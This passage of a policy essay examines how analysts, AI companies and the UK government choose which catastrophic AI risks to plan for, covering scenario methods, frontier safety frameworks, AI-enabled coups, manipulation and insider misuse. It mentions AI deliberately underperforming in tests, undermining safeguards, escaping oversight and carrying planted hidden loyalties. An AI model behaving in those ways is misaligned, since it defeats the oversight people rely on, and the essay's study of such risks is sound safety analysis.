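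But a scenario can also be too detailed. A bomb at that exact corner at that exact time has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to estimate the likelihood of a family of similar attacks. They must decide how similar attacks have to be to belong to the same family, and if two families overlap, they will count some attacks twice.

The procedure is also designed to exclude slow change. It might produce a good story about a coup, but it would miss a government that extends its surveillance a little every year. Nobody knows how many scenarios remain unimagined, so a hundred stories might cover most of the danger or very little of it. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that doing all this work could make people overconfident about whatever is left.

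### Grids and pathways

Analysts can use a grid to find gaps more systematically. Chin describes catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether people or AI systems cause it, and whether it follows directly or as a side effect of an earlier change. One dimension has three options and the other six have two each, which makes 192 combinations, half of which involve deliberate harm.

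Chin applies the grid to six well-known risks, from biological weapons to wars that follow an AI race. His examples fill only three of the 96 combinations for deliberate harm, and in all three a single capable AI system leads to harm by a direct route. The empty combinations are a good place to start looking for unlisted scenarios. Many may make no sense, but some describe real possibilities, such as an attack on banks that spreads through feedback between systems, or a propaganda campaign that does its damage through an epidemic.

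*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) does something similar on a smaller scale, varying each kind of crisis along three axes. For power concentration, the axes are whether anyone intends it, whether the people involved have the authority to use AI in this way, and whether AI acts without human approval. These three yes-or-no questions give eight versions. An analyst who had thought only of rebels would also have to consider a president acting within his authority, or a concentration of power that nobody planned.

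A grid can still put very different dangers in the same cell. Chin notes that AI surveillance by an authoritarian state has similar dimensions to a biological attack but happens in a completely different way. To tell such risks apart, he traces each one from a hazard, such as a model with biological skills, through an event to its consequences. This works well for a biological attack but less well for war between states. His entry for the event there is "Could be triggered by any event", so planners learn very little from it about what to prevent.

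Sienicki and Sienicki follow such pathways further, to human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, or the permanent loss of human control over the future. A typical path begins with a dangerous use or failure of AI that has serious real-world effects. The effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a worldwide catastrophe follows, and people cannot recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and RAND's extinction study reached its reassuring finding about nuclear launches by examining one of them.

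This approach helps analysts decide where to intervene and identify arguments that skip the steps between an intelligent machine and the end of the world. However, neither Chin nor Sienicki and Sienicki estimate the probability of any pathway. Blocking one pathway also does not make people safe if an attacker can use another.

### Assuming the disaster has happened

In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to explain why. This makes it easier to raise awkward possibilities, because nobody has to argue that the failure will happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two imagined attacks.

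The study covers only biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that these are the main concerns of AI companies and government testing institutes. The study's threshold for a major attack also comes from existing AI laws and matches the casualty and damage figures in SB 53. These choices make the study easy for companies and regulators to use, but they also mean that it applied a method well suited to finding unlisted dangers only to listed ones.

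A Breaking Defense commentary (2026) objects to this focus and urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Boko Haram's bombs support that view, as does CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A pre-mortem of one dramatic attack could easily miss the harm from many ordinary attacks that AI makes slightly deadlier.

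Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly protected model that a company controls. This rules out only well-protected company models, but it could still be wrong, and governments can use it to decide where to look. He also expected open-weight models to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by about Christmas 2026. Unlike the first prediction, anyone can check this one without waiting for a major attack.

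A pre-mortem assumes that a disaster has happened, so it cannot show how likely that disaster is. But it can be used for scenarios other than terrorism. For example, a parliament could ask its security staff to imagine that the president dissolved it last night with the help of military AI, and to explain which of them missed the warning signs.

### Assuming a particular future

Threat models can also start from assumptions about how the world develops. The philosopher Adam Bales calls these models conditional, because they assess the risk only for futures in which the assumptions hold. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Bales assumes that AI becomes much more capable and widespread, that no single government or company comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to respond, and that AI agents do not pursue limitless goals.

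He argues that in that future, AI could cause many separate harms, such as disinformation, wider access to weapons and greater inequality. These could make one another much worse and together cause an existential catastrophe, even if no single harm on an official list would be catastrophic by itself. For example, a country weakened by unemployment might respond badly to a cyberattack, and false stories about who was behind the attack might then start a conflict.

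Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as better defence against hackers, so his argument cannot yield a balanced probability. To get one, an analyst would also need to know how likely the assumed future is. If it had a 40% chance, and a catastrophe within it had a 5% chance, this route would add two percentage points to the overall risk. People who forget that the 5% applies only within that future will overestimate the risk. The model also does not cover a world that one government already dominates, which the argument for permanent tyranny depends on.

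*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers a narrower condition, examining how the danger of catastrophic terrorism would change if conflicts not involving the great powers became more common. It calculates expected harm by multiplying how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed, and how much damage they do. If each rose by 20%, expected harm would rise by 73%. The study concludes that more such conflict would probably increase expected harm, but notes that the effect could be lower or much higher. It uses phrases such as "realistic possibility" instead of percentages, which seems more honest given how little evidence there is.

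### One scenario, two answers

An invented scenario, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a government lets AI manage the country's payment systems to stop fraud. During a national emergency, the president orders the AI to block the bank accounts of anyone who organises against him. Nobody dies, and most people can shop as usual.

Underwriters might estimate that this happens once in 200 years and costs $30 billion in frozen assets and lost trade, for an expected loss of $150 million a year. If a large cyberattack happens once in 50 years and costs $50 billion, its expected loss is $1 billion a year. On this basis, the cyberattack deserves nearly seven times as much attention.

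A pathway analyst would instead ask what has to go wrong over the next ten years. Sienicki and Sienicki would not assign numbers to the steps, but doing so makes the comparison clearer.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The president takes emergency powers | 20% |
| AI can block accounts without a person approving each order | 50% |
| Officials, banks and courts fail to stop him | 30% |
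| Opponents fail to recover through cash, foreign help or a later election | 20% |

He has a 3% chance of blocking the accounts, and there is a 0.6% chance that the opposition never recovers. The underwriters' estimate of once in 200 years is about 5% over a decade, so the two methods give roughly similar likelihoods for the crackdown. The underwriters and the pathway analyst disagree about how much it matters, because the underwriters count the money lost and the analyst counts the end of effective opposition, which has no price.

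Analysts can also use the pathway to look for remedies. If a rule requiring human approval cut the chance in the second row from 50% to 10%, both results would fall by four-fifths. The underwriters' figure doesn't show this effect, but it is much easier to compare with other risks, as a finance ministry with a limited budget would need to do.

### Vivid stories and shared assumptions

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, just as each extra stage lowers a plotter's chance of completing a coup. People often think a detailed story is more likely, because names, dates and motives make it seem more real. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, criticise policymakers for using fiction of this kind to predict the effects of AI, and for replacing probabilities with worst cases.

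Breaking a scenario into steps can also make it seem too unlikely. A sceptic who divides a plot into ten steps and gives each a 60% chance will conclude that it has a 0.6% chance of success. That may be far too low if the plotters can try again, skip a step or find another way round. Analysts can guard against this by estimating the chance of the broad outcome before they read the scenario, then comparing that estimate with the one calculated from the steps. A large difference means at least one of the estimates needs more work.

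Averaging the views of 272 people removes many individual mistakes, but not those that come from shared assumptions. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and Saeri and colleagues recruited some of them through colleagues' recommendations. Everyone on the panel was an expert on AI and its harms, but a political scientist who has spent years interviewing soldiers might notice more about coups than another AI researcher would.

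*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends bringing in historians of technology, cognitive scientists and others who might challenge forecasters' assumptions. A more varied panel will probably disagree more, which makes its average forecast less clear but improves its list of scenarios. The paper also points out that a 20% forecast does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change the odds.

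### Whether to publish a dangerous scenario

Someone who wants to cause a disaster could also read the published scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues would publish every story their agency writes, while Sienicki and Sienicki leave out anything that would work as instructions. The case for publishing is that it lets outsiders find mistakes, defenders prepare, and citizens judge whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. A government can also use secret scenarios to justify almost any measure.

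Whether to publish a scenario should depend on who would learn something new from it. A general who could mount a coup already knows how his army works, so a published account of AI-enabled coups mostly helps the people who might stop him. A published method for making a pathogen more dangerous would mostly help attackers, who may lack exactly that knowledge, since most readers could do nothing with it.

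The Atlanta exercise suggests a compromise. It gives the place, the weather and the amount of radioactive material, which insurers need to estimate the damage, but it does not explain how the bomber got the material. An agency could publish the consequences of an attack in detail and keep the preparations vague. Because the likelihood of an attack depends mainly on the preparations, the public could check the damage estimate but would have to trust the probability estimate. A small group of cleared reviewers from outside the agency could check the probability estimate.

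Keeping scenarios secret may also protect less than it used to. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced workable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. If a chatbot will write the plan on request, withholding a general scenario mainly keeps it from defenders. Practical details that chatbots can't yet supply are still worth keeping secret.

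## How AI companies choose which risks to plan for

Analysts can describe far more disasters than any AI company could test for. The largest developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies. Their shared features include conditions for halting development and an intention not to underestimate a model's abilities in testing. The companies differ more in how they choose the risks, and that choice affects whether anyone on staff has the job of preparing for a coup or a war.

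### How OpenAI replaced tripwires with criteria

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which had four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, survive and improve itself without people). The company described them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. By that reasoning, a coup didn't need its own category, because a plotter would want a model that could hack, persuade or act alone, and tests for those skills should give some warning.

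A tripwire helps only with catastrophes that someone has anticipated. OpenAI called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. It said it would keep considering whether to add categories, follow outside research and watch for new kinds of misuse.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the tripwires with five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. It now gives a capability its closest attention only if the risk meets all five:

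1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the company's threshold for severe harm.
4. Net new: the same people could not have caused the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

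OpenAI selected three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development.

Five of OpenAI's "Research Categories" don't meet its criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests, and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for them, and may promote them later.

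OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework no longer names the search for unknown unknowns as a commitment. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this defeats the purpose, because OpenAI will now respond to an unknown danger by revising the framework once the danger is known. The criticism is largely fair. OpenAI still reviews its risk categories periodically and consults outside experts, but a promise to update a list when new information arrives is weaker than a promise to look for that information.

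It is also unclear who would look for these risks. The 2023 version gave much of this work to a dedicated preparedness team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Why persuasion left the list and partly came back

In 2023, OpenAI rated its models' persuasion risk on four levels. A model reached "High" if it could match a "country-wide change agent", and "Critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said a Critical model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

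The 2025 version dropped the persuasion category, a change that Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put in its headline. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without saying which ones, and that many persuasion risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not make persuasion a Research Category either. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns it to the company's Model Spec (a public document about how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

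thezvi objected that OpenAI was treating persuasion as mundane and reversible when future persuasion might be neither. The later experiments give OpenAI some support, because most of the effect of a conversation with AI faded within a year. But they did not test a company that slants an assistant people use every day.

The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec may protect users from a manipulative customer, but they would not do much to restrain a company that wanted to manipulate its own users, because OpenAI writes the rules and can change them. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. It admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

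OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the first three but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and describes no levels of manipulative ability, while it gives three levels for each of the other categories.

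OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often works better against influence operations than testing it beforehand. This makes sense for a foreign troll farm, because investigators may learn more from its accounts than from laboratory tests of the model. Monitoring is a less reassuring safeguard against manipulation that OpenAI itself might carry out, because OpenAI would also do the monitoring.

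OpenAI kept its five criteria when it added manipulation back. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company therefore has one list of risks based on its own judgement and a longer one for regulators.

OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework again after the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach covering training as well as release. The changes it described concern monitoring, security and making models behave as intended. They mainly address loss of control, and the announcement adds no category for power or manipulation.

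By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. These reviews determine how carefully OpenAI handles the risks it has chosen to plan for. Its latest published criteria for choosing those risks appear to be the ones from April 2025.

### How Anthropic sets its priorities

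Anthropic chooses which risks to plan for by weighing several considerations together, and a risk does not have to meet all of them. An appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report lists these considerations. Anthropic starts with the size and likelihood of the damage, then asks whether AI clearly adds to the danger and whether the scenario seems realistic given history. It gives extra weight to threats that come with little warning, because prevention matters more when there will be no time to respond. A threat can also get higher priority if working on it would prepare the company for others.

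Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its staff across many. It chose four: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research and development. It left out cyberattacks, which are on OpenAI's list, though a separate threat intelligence team at Anthropic studies them.

The appendix doesn't require a risk to be measurable, so Anthropic can include dangers that OpenAI's wording might exclude. Anthropic gives a full section to its scenario for new biological weapons, even though it calls the scenario "an inherently uncertain threat model". It rated the risk as low, "with substantial uncertainty".

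Anthropic covers the scenario closest to a coup under automated research. It warns that AI under human control could speed up science enough to "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". This closely resembles Forethought's concern about a company or country getting far ahead of its rivals. But Anthropic's precautions deal mainly with the technology. It monitors how well its models do research and checks whether they have dangerous goals. Neither precaution would reveal dangerous goals in the person directing an obedient model.

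Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to automate the necessary work. That judgement is dated because the company has since built stronger models, including Mythos.

An AI-enabled coup would score fairly high on Anthropic's criteria. There have been hundreds of coups, AI would play a distinct part by replacing human supporters, and a hidden loyalty in an AI system might give no warning. It is uncertain how likely such a coup is. Anthropic explains its criteria but does not show how it scored the scenarios it left out, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered coups and judged them improbable or never assessed them.

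Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework behind the Risk Reports, several times that spring, reaching version 3.3 on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). The company clarified that its threshold for AI research means AI doubling the overall pace of AI progress, rather than doubling researchers' productivity. It also revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None of the changes it announced added a category for manipulation or the seizure of power.

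### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The threshold in Google DeepMind (2025) covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company says it matches its precautions to the severity of a risk. In April 2026 it added another set of capability levels in certain areas.

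The words "substantially" and "high-stakes" in Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold leave testers a lot of room for judgement, but the threshold at least commits the company to looking for the ability to manipulate people. Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a capability to test, while OpenAI treats it mostly as behaviour to police after release, so the two companies could read the same persuasion experiments and act on them differently.

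Google DeepMind also leaves some dangers to others. In a 2025 paper on technical safety, its researchers set aside "structural risks", which are harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one AI system. They reasoned that each needs its own approach and that many require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. This is a good reason for a company not to take charge of preventing mass unemployment or an arms race, but it doesn't justify ignoring coups, since changing the leader's behaviour could prevent one.

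Meta's framework of February 2025 requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adds that the risk must be measurable. Meta's framework concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons even without that criterion, so measurability can't be the only reason company lists are short. xAI's framework of August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control and depends heavily on benchmarks, standard tests that produce a score. One of them measures how often a model lies under pressure. That score is easy to check but is little help in predicting what a government or a chief executive might do with an honest, obedient model.

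### Four scenarios against OpenAI's criteria

The table applies OpenAI's five criteria to four extreme misuses of AI. The judgements are an independent reading of the company's wording. "War" here means a government using AI to prepare a surprise attack on another great power.

| Criterion | AI-enabled coup | Permanent tyranny | Mass manipulation | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Barely | Yes, for a temporary effect | Yes |
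| Measurable | In part | No | In part | No |
| Severe | Yes, if violent | Not if bloodless | Only by causing another harm | Yes |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Yes, in scale and cost | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

A coup comes closest to qualifying. Forethought describes a causal chain that could lead to one in an established democracy. A coup that relied on machines instead of soldiers would be new, and people would feel its effects immediately. A risk meets the severity test if just one plausible version of it would kill or gravely injure thousands, and a coup that led to civil war could do that. Coups are kept off the list because the risk is hard to measure. Testers can measure how well a model hacks or plans, but those scores don't closely track the danger, which depends on who commands the model and how many soldiers machines have replaced.

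Permanent tyranny fails the measurement criterion more clearly, because no test before release could show whether a regime would last a thousand years. A bloodless tyranny also falls outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, even if it is permanent. OpenAI could close this gap without a new test by adding the permanent loss of political freedom to its definition.

Mass manipulation is the easiest of the four to study, and OpenAI once had risk levels for it. But a test that shows a model changing someone's opinion by 13 points does not measure how much harm that would do to a country. Persuasion seems to fail the severity criterion and the fifth criterion because it does its worst harm through other events and its effects fade. Both grounds for excluding it are weaker for a short campaign during a coup.

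War is easily severe enough to qualify, but great powers could already destroy one another with the weapons of 2021. The outcome is new only if AI enables an attack they couldn't carry out then, such as finding and destroying nearly all of a rival's hidden missiles. The danger also depends on what governments believe about each other, which no test of a model can measure.

On this reading, no single criterion excludes all the extreme scenarios. The measurement criterion excludes the most, but a company that dropped it would still exclude manipulation and might also exclude war and a bloodless tyranny.

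The criteria also give no reason for leaving coups out of the Research Categories. Those categories are for capabilities that fail OpenAI's main test but could still contribute to severe harm, which describes the capabilities behind an AI-enabled coup fairly well. OpenAI could reply that a coup is an outcome rather than a capability, and that it already tracks hacking. Its Critical level for cybersecurity mentions attacks on military systems.

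That reply is partly right, because a plotter who needed those hacking skills would need a model that had crossed the threshold, so the company would at least know that the ability existed. But most of the safeguards against misuse at that point are meant to stop malicious customers. One of these safeguards limits access to people the company trusts, who may include a president with a government contract or the company's own chief executive.

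### Whether a risk should have to be measurable

Critics can argue that a company that requires risks to be measurable will prepare for whichever are easiest to test. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons gives this some support. In 2025, the company moved nuclear risks to its Research Categories despite their severity, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

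Companies can reply that a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. If a company promised never to release a model that would make a coup feasible, its managers would argue about every release, and whoever had the most authority would probably win. A test that staff agree on in advance is harder to dismiss when a release is worth billions of dollars.

Events in August 2026 support this reply. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It added monitoring whenever Astra used tools and kept many Astra projects paused until they met stricter security requirements. The Hugging Face break-in also influenced its decisions, but the threshold clearly mattered. OpenAI might have found it much harder to justify these measures if its framework had referred only to unspecified dangers.

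A poor test can also cause many unnecessary halts in development. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 dangerous and 190 safe ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A company that halted development at every alarm would soon stop trusting the test.

How accurately a company needs to measure a risk depends on what it will do with the result. Halting a large training run is expensive, so it makes sense to require good evidence first. Keeping a record of what senior staff ask a model to do is cheap and requires no measurement. A company that requires every risk to be measurable before giving it serious attention demands the same kind of evidence for a cheap precaution as for a shutdown. For manipulation, OpenAI already relies on monitoring because it has no adequate test.

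Even the risks that count as measurable can be measured only in part. OpenAI's biological tests measure whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, but not how many terrorists want such a weapon. By the same standard, a company could test whether its model helps users plan a coup, obeys a commander's plainly illegal orders, or hides a loyalty that auditors have planted in it. Good results on these tests would not rule out a coup, but good results on the biological tests don't rule out an attack either.

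Companies are also relying more on judgement in the established risk categories. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't show otherwise. If companies can act despite that much uncertainty about hacking or biology, they can't consistently use imperfect evidence as a reason to dismiss coups.

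It is therefore reasonable to require that a danger be measurable before a rule automatically stops a release or a training run, but this requirement is too strict for deciding which dangers deserve staff, research and basic precautions. OpenAI's Research Categories could serve that purpose, since they let a company work on a danger before it has a good test. So far, OpenAI has filled them mostly with ways an AI system might act on its own or escape oversight.

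### When the danger is the company's own leaders

A company assessing misuse by its customers has an incentive to underrate the risk, because restrictions can reduce its sales. The conflict of interest is more serious when the person who might misuse the AI is the chief executive, who can influence which questions the company asks, who answers them and what it does with the answers.

Under OpenAI's formal process, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. In its November 2026 description of the process, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which does not clearly promise a review every time. This process could catch a careless release, but it gives the final management decision to the same leaders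 who would have to be under suspicion in a coup.

The process also divides safeguards into those against malicious users and those against a misbehaving model. Neither group clearly covers a chief executive who has a model secretly trained to obey him. OpenAI has partly recognised this gap, writing that its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. That requirement would be a good basis for a threat model about the company's leaders, if OpenAI chose to write one.

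Anthropic does not claim that its stronger level of protection against model theft would stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders with persistent access to the systems that run the models. It widened this exclusion in May 2025, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The exclusion reflects what security can realistically prevent and doesn't imply that the company considers insiders harmless. But a chief executive would not have to steal the model, because he could order people to give him access.

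Outside review is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic has taken a step towards it. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It can also approve the choice of reviewers, so management can't just pick friendly ones. But the reviewers start from the threats Anthropic decided to include. If the trust could also commission a report on a danger that management had left out, the company's leaders would have less control over which dangers are examined.

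An outside reviewer would face the same obstacles as an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty, and could not certify anyone's intentions. But a company's own finding that its leaders are trustworthy would be much weaker evidence than an outside review, because outsiders would expect that finding whether or not the company was honest.

Employees may notice a problem before any reviewer does. Both companies let staff report possible breaches of their frameworks, and in March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that expanded its reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries. But an engineer who is told to give one executive private access to an unreleased model can't easily report a breach if the framework has no rule against it. If the framework barred everyone, including the chief executive, from using the strongest models without a record that others can inspect, the engineer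 could report a breach without anyone first having to measure the risk of a coup.

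## How governments choose, and who is responsible

An engineer who suspects a chief executive of misusing a model needs to be able to tell someone outside the company. A government can demand records, question staff and punish offenders, and it has a duty to protect people from dangers that no company would profit from studying. But ministries have limited staff too, and their own rules for deciding which disasters to plan for.

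### Britain's reasonable worst case

Britain explains its rules in unusual detail. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious threats to the country. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) defines as the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations.

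A flood planner needs to know how many people might need rescuing at once. Planning for an average flood would leave too few boats, while planning for the largest physically possible flood would require more than the country could buy. Under guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), scenarios should be "challenging yet plausible" and draw on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Every department works to the same standard, so nobody compares the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

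Officials then score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. These are the bands for likelihood and for two of the measures of impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
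| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks. For an attack, officials weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. The overall impact score also covers essential services, public behaviour, the environment, international relations and security, which includes damage to the police, the armed forces and the criminal justice system. A bloodless coup could therefore score highly, although it would meet neither the casualty nor the damage threshold in California's SB 53.

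Officials exclude the extreme version of a risk at an earlier stage, when they write the scenario. Suppose a cyberattack on the power grid had a 4% chance of killing 2,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million. The first version would account for 80 expected deaths and the second for 1,000. A planner who discounted the second as a highly unlikely variation would prepare for the more likely disaster and leave out most of the expected harm. The register includes risks with a likelihood below 0.2%, so low probability alone doesn't exclude a risk, but discounting highly unlikely variations removes the worst versions of the risks it lists.

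The scale for deaths also gives the same score to every disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. In the register's current pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. If 1% of those people died, Britain would lose about 345,000 people, but the pandemic would score the same for deaths as an explosion that killed 1,001.

For AI, the two-year period may matter more than either of these rules. The coup that Forethought describes requires machines that can replace soldiers. If such machines are five years away, officials would be right to rate the chance of such a coup in the next two years as close to zero. But it is easiest to regulate those machines before an army buys them, so a correct score could still lead to bad planning. The preference for precedent has a similar effect, because nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup.

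Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that emergency planners have to limit the scenarios they consider. Local officials use the register to decide how many hospital beds or generators they need, and a scenario in which every country fails at once would be of very little use for that. The government also accepts that it can't identify every risk, so it prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and keeps stockpiles and response teams usable whatever the cause.

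This works well for a cascading failure, because a hospital needs the same generator whether a hacker or a storm cut the power. But it doesn't work for a coup, because the plotter may command the response teams.

Even for familiar dangers, a single scenario can mislead. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for flu would largely work for other respiratory diseases. After COVID-19, officials began to use several scenarios where one wasn't enough. The same change would help with AI, since a plan for a criminal gang with a powerful model would be of little use against a general who had one. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) follows the same standard as the register and also discounts "extreme or implausible variations", so the method's limits apply beyond the register.

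### Where AI appears in British planning

The UK government published its current risk register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. Officials added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water, data and police systems, a wider failure of digital services, and interference in the democratic process (Defence Online, 2026). According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), AI can make cyberattacks faster and more efficient, and put them within reach of less skilled attackers.

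Officials class AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as a terrorist attack, that needs an emergency response. The government thinks probabilities work poorly for chronic risks, so it assesses them separately and leaves them off the register's matrix of likelihood and impact.

An AI-enabled coup doesn't fit easily as either an acute or a chronic risk. The seizure of power might take a night, but the conditions for it could develop over ten years as an army replaced its soldiers with AI. Departments have to show how chronic risks such as AI affect the acute risks they are responsible for. This should help with cyberattacks and pandemics, but much less with an event the register doesn't list. The 89 risks in the 2025 register include a terrorist attack on the government,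 but not a seizure of power by people inside it. The classified version may go further, though outsiders can't check.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 long-term risks, describes a wider range of misuse. Its chapter on AI includes disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It also warns that an AI arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. A related chapter includes a scenario in which dominant technology companies threaten to leave unless governments give them low taxes and light regulation. This scenario falls well short of a coup, but it is the closest the analysis comes to describing a company gaining power over a state.

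The same document explains how an organisation can look for new scenarios. Staff choose several chronic risks, at random if they like, and write short stories about how these might combine, tracing the consequences up to 20 years ahead. The document recommends starting with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable. British officials use a much stricter process to decide which disasters to prepare for than this fairly open way of imagining them, so a scenario such as a coup could come up in the workshop and never be added to the register.

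The Government Office for Science also plans for AI. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which carries a notice that it is not government policy, is meant to help policymakers deal with uncertainty. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), it describes five possible futures, including one in which AI progress takes off, many people lose their jobs and the technology poses "severe risks".

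In February 2026 an independent MP, Iqbal Mohamed, asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which covers the "full spectrum" of AI risks to the country, including loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not promise an entry in the national register, or say whether the department's register covers misuse by British ministers or officers.

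The new entry on democratic interference could have filled part of this gap, but it seems to be aimed at foreign interference. It followed new measures to tighten checks on company donations and cap overseas ones, and the guide to the register discusses attempts to undermine democracy under threats from foreign states. A prime minister who used a state-controlled chatbot to mislead voters would damage democracy as much as a foreign government that did so, and officials might find it much harder to list the prime minister as a threat.

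### What the AI Security Institute studies

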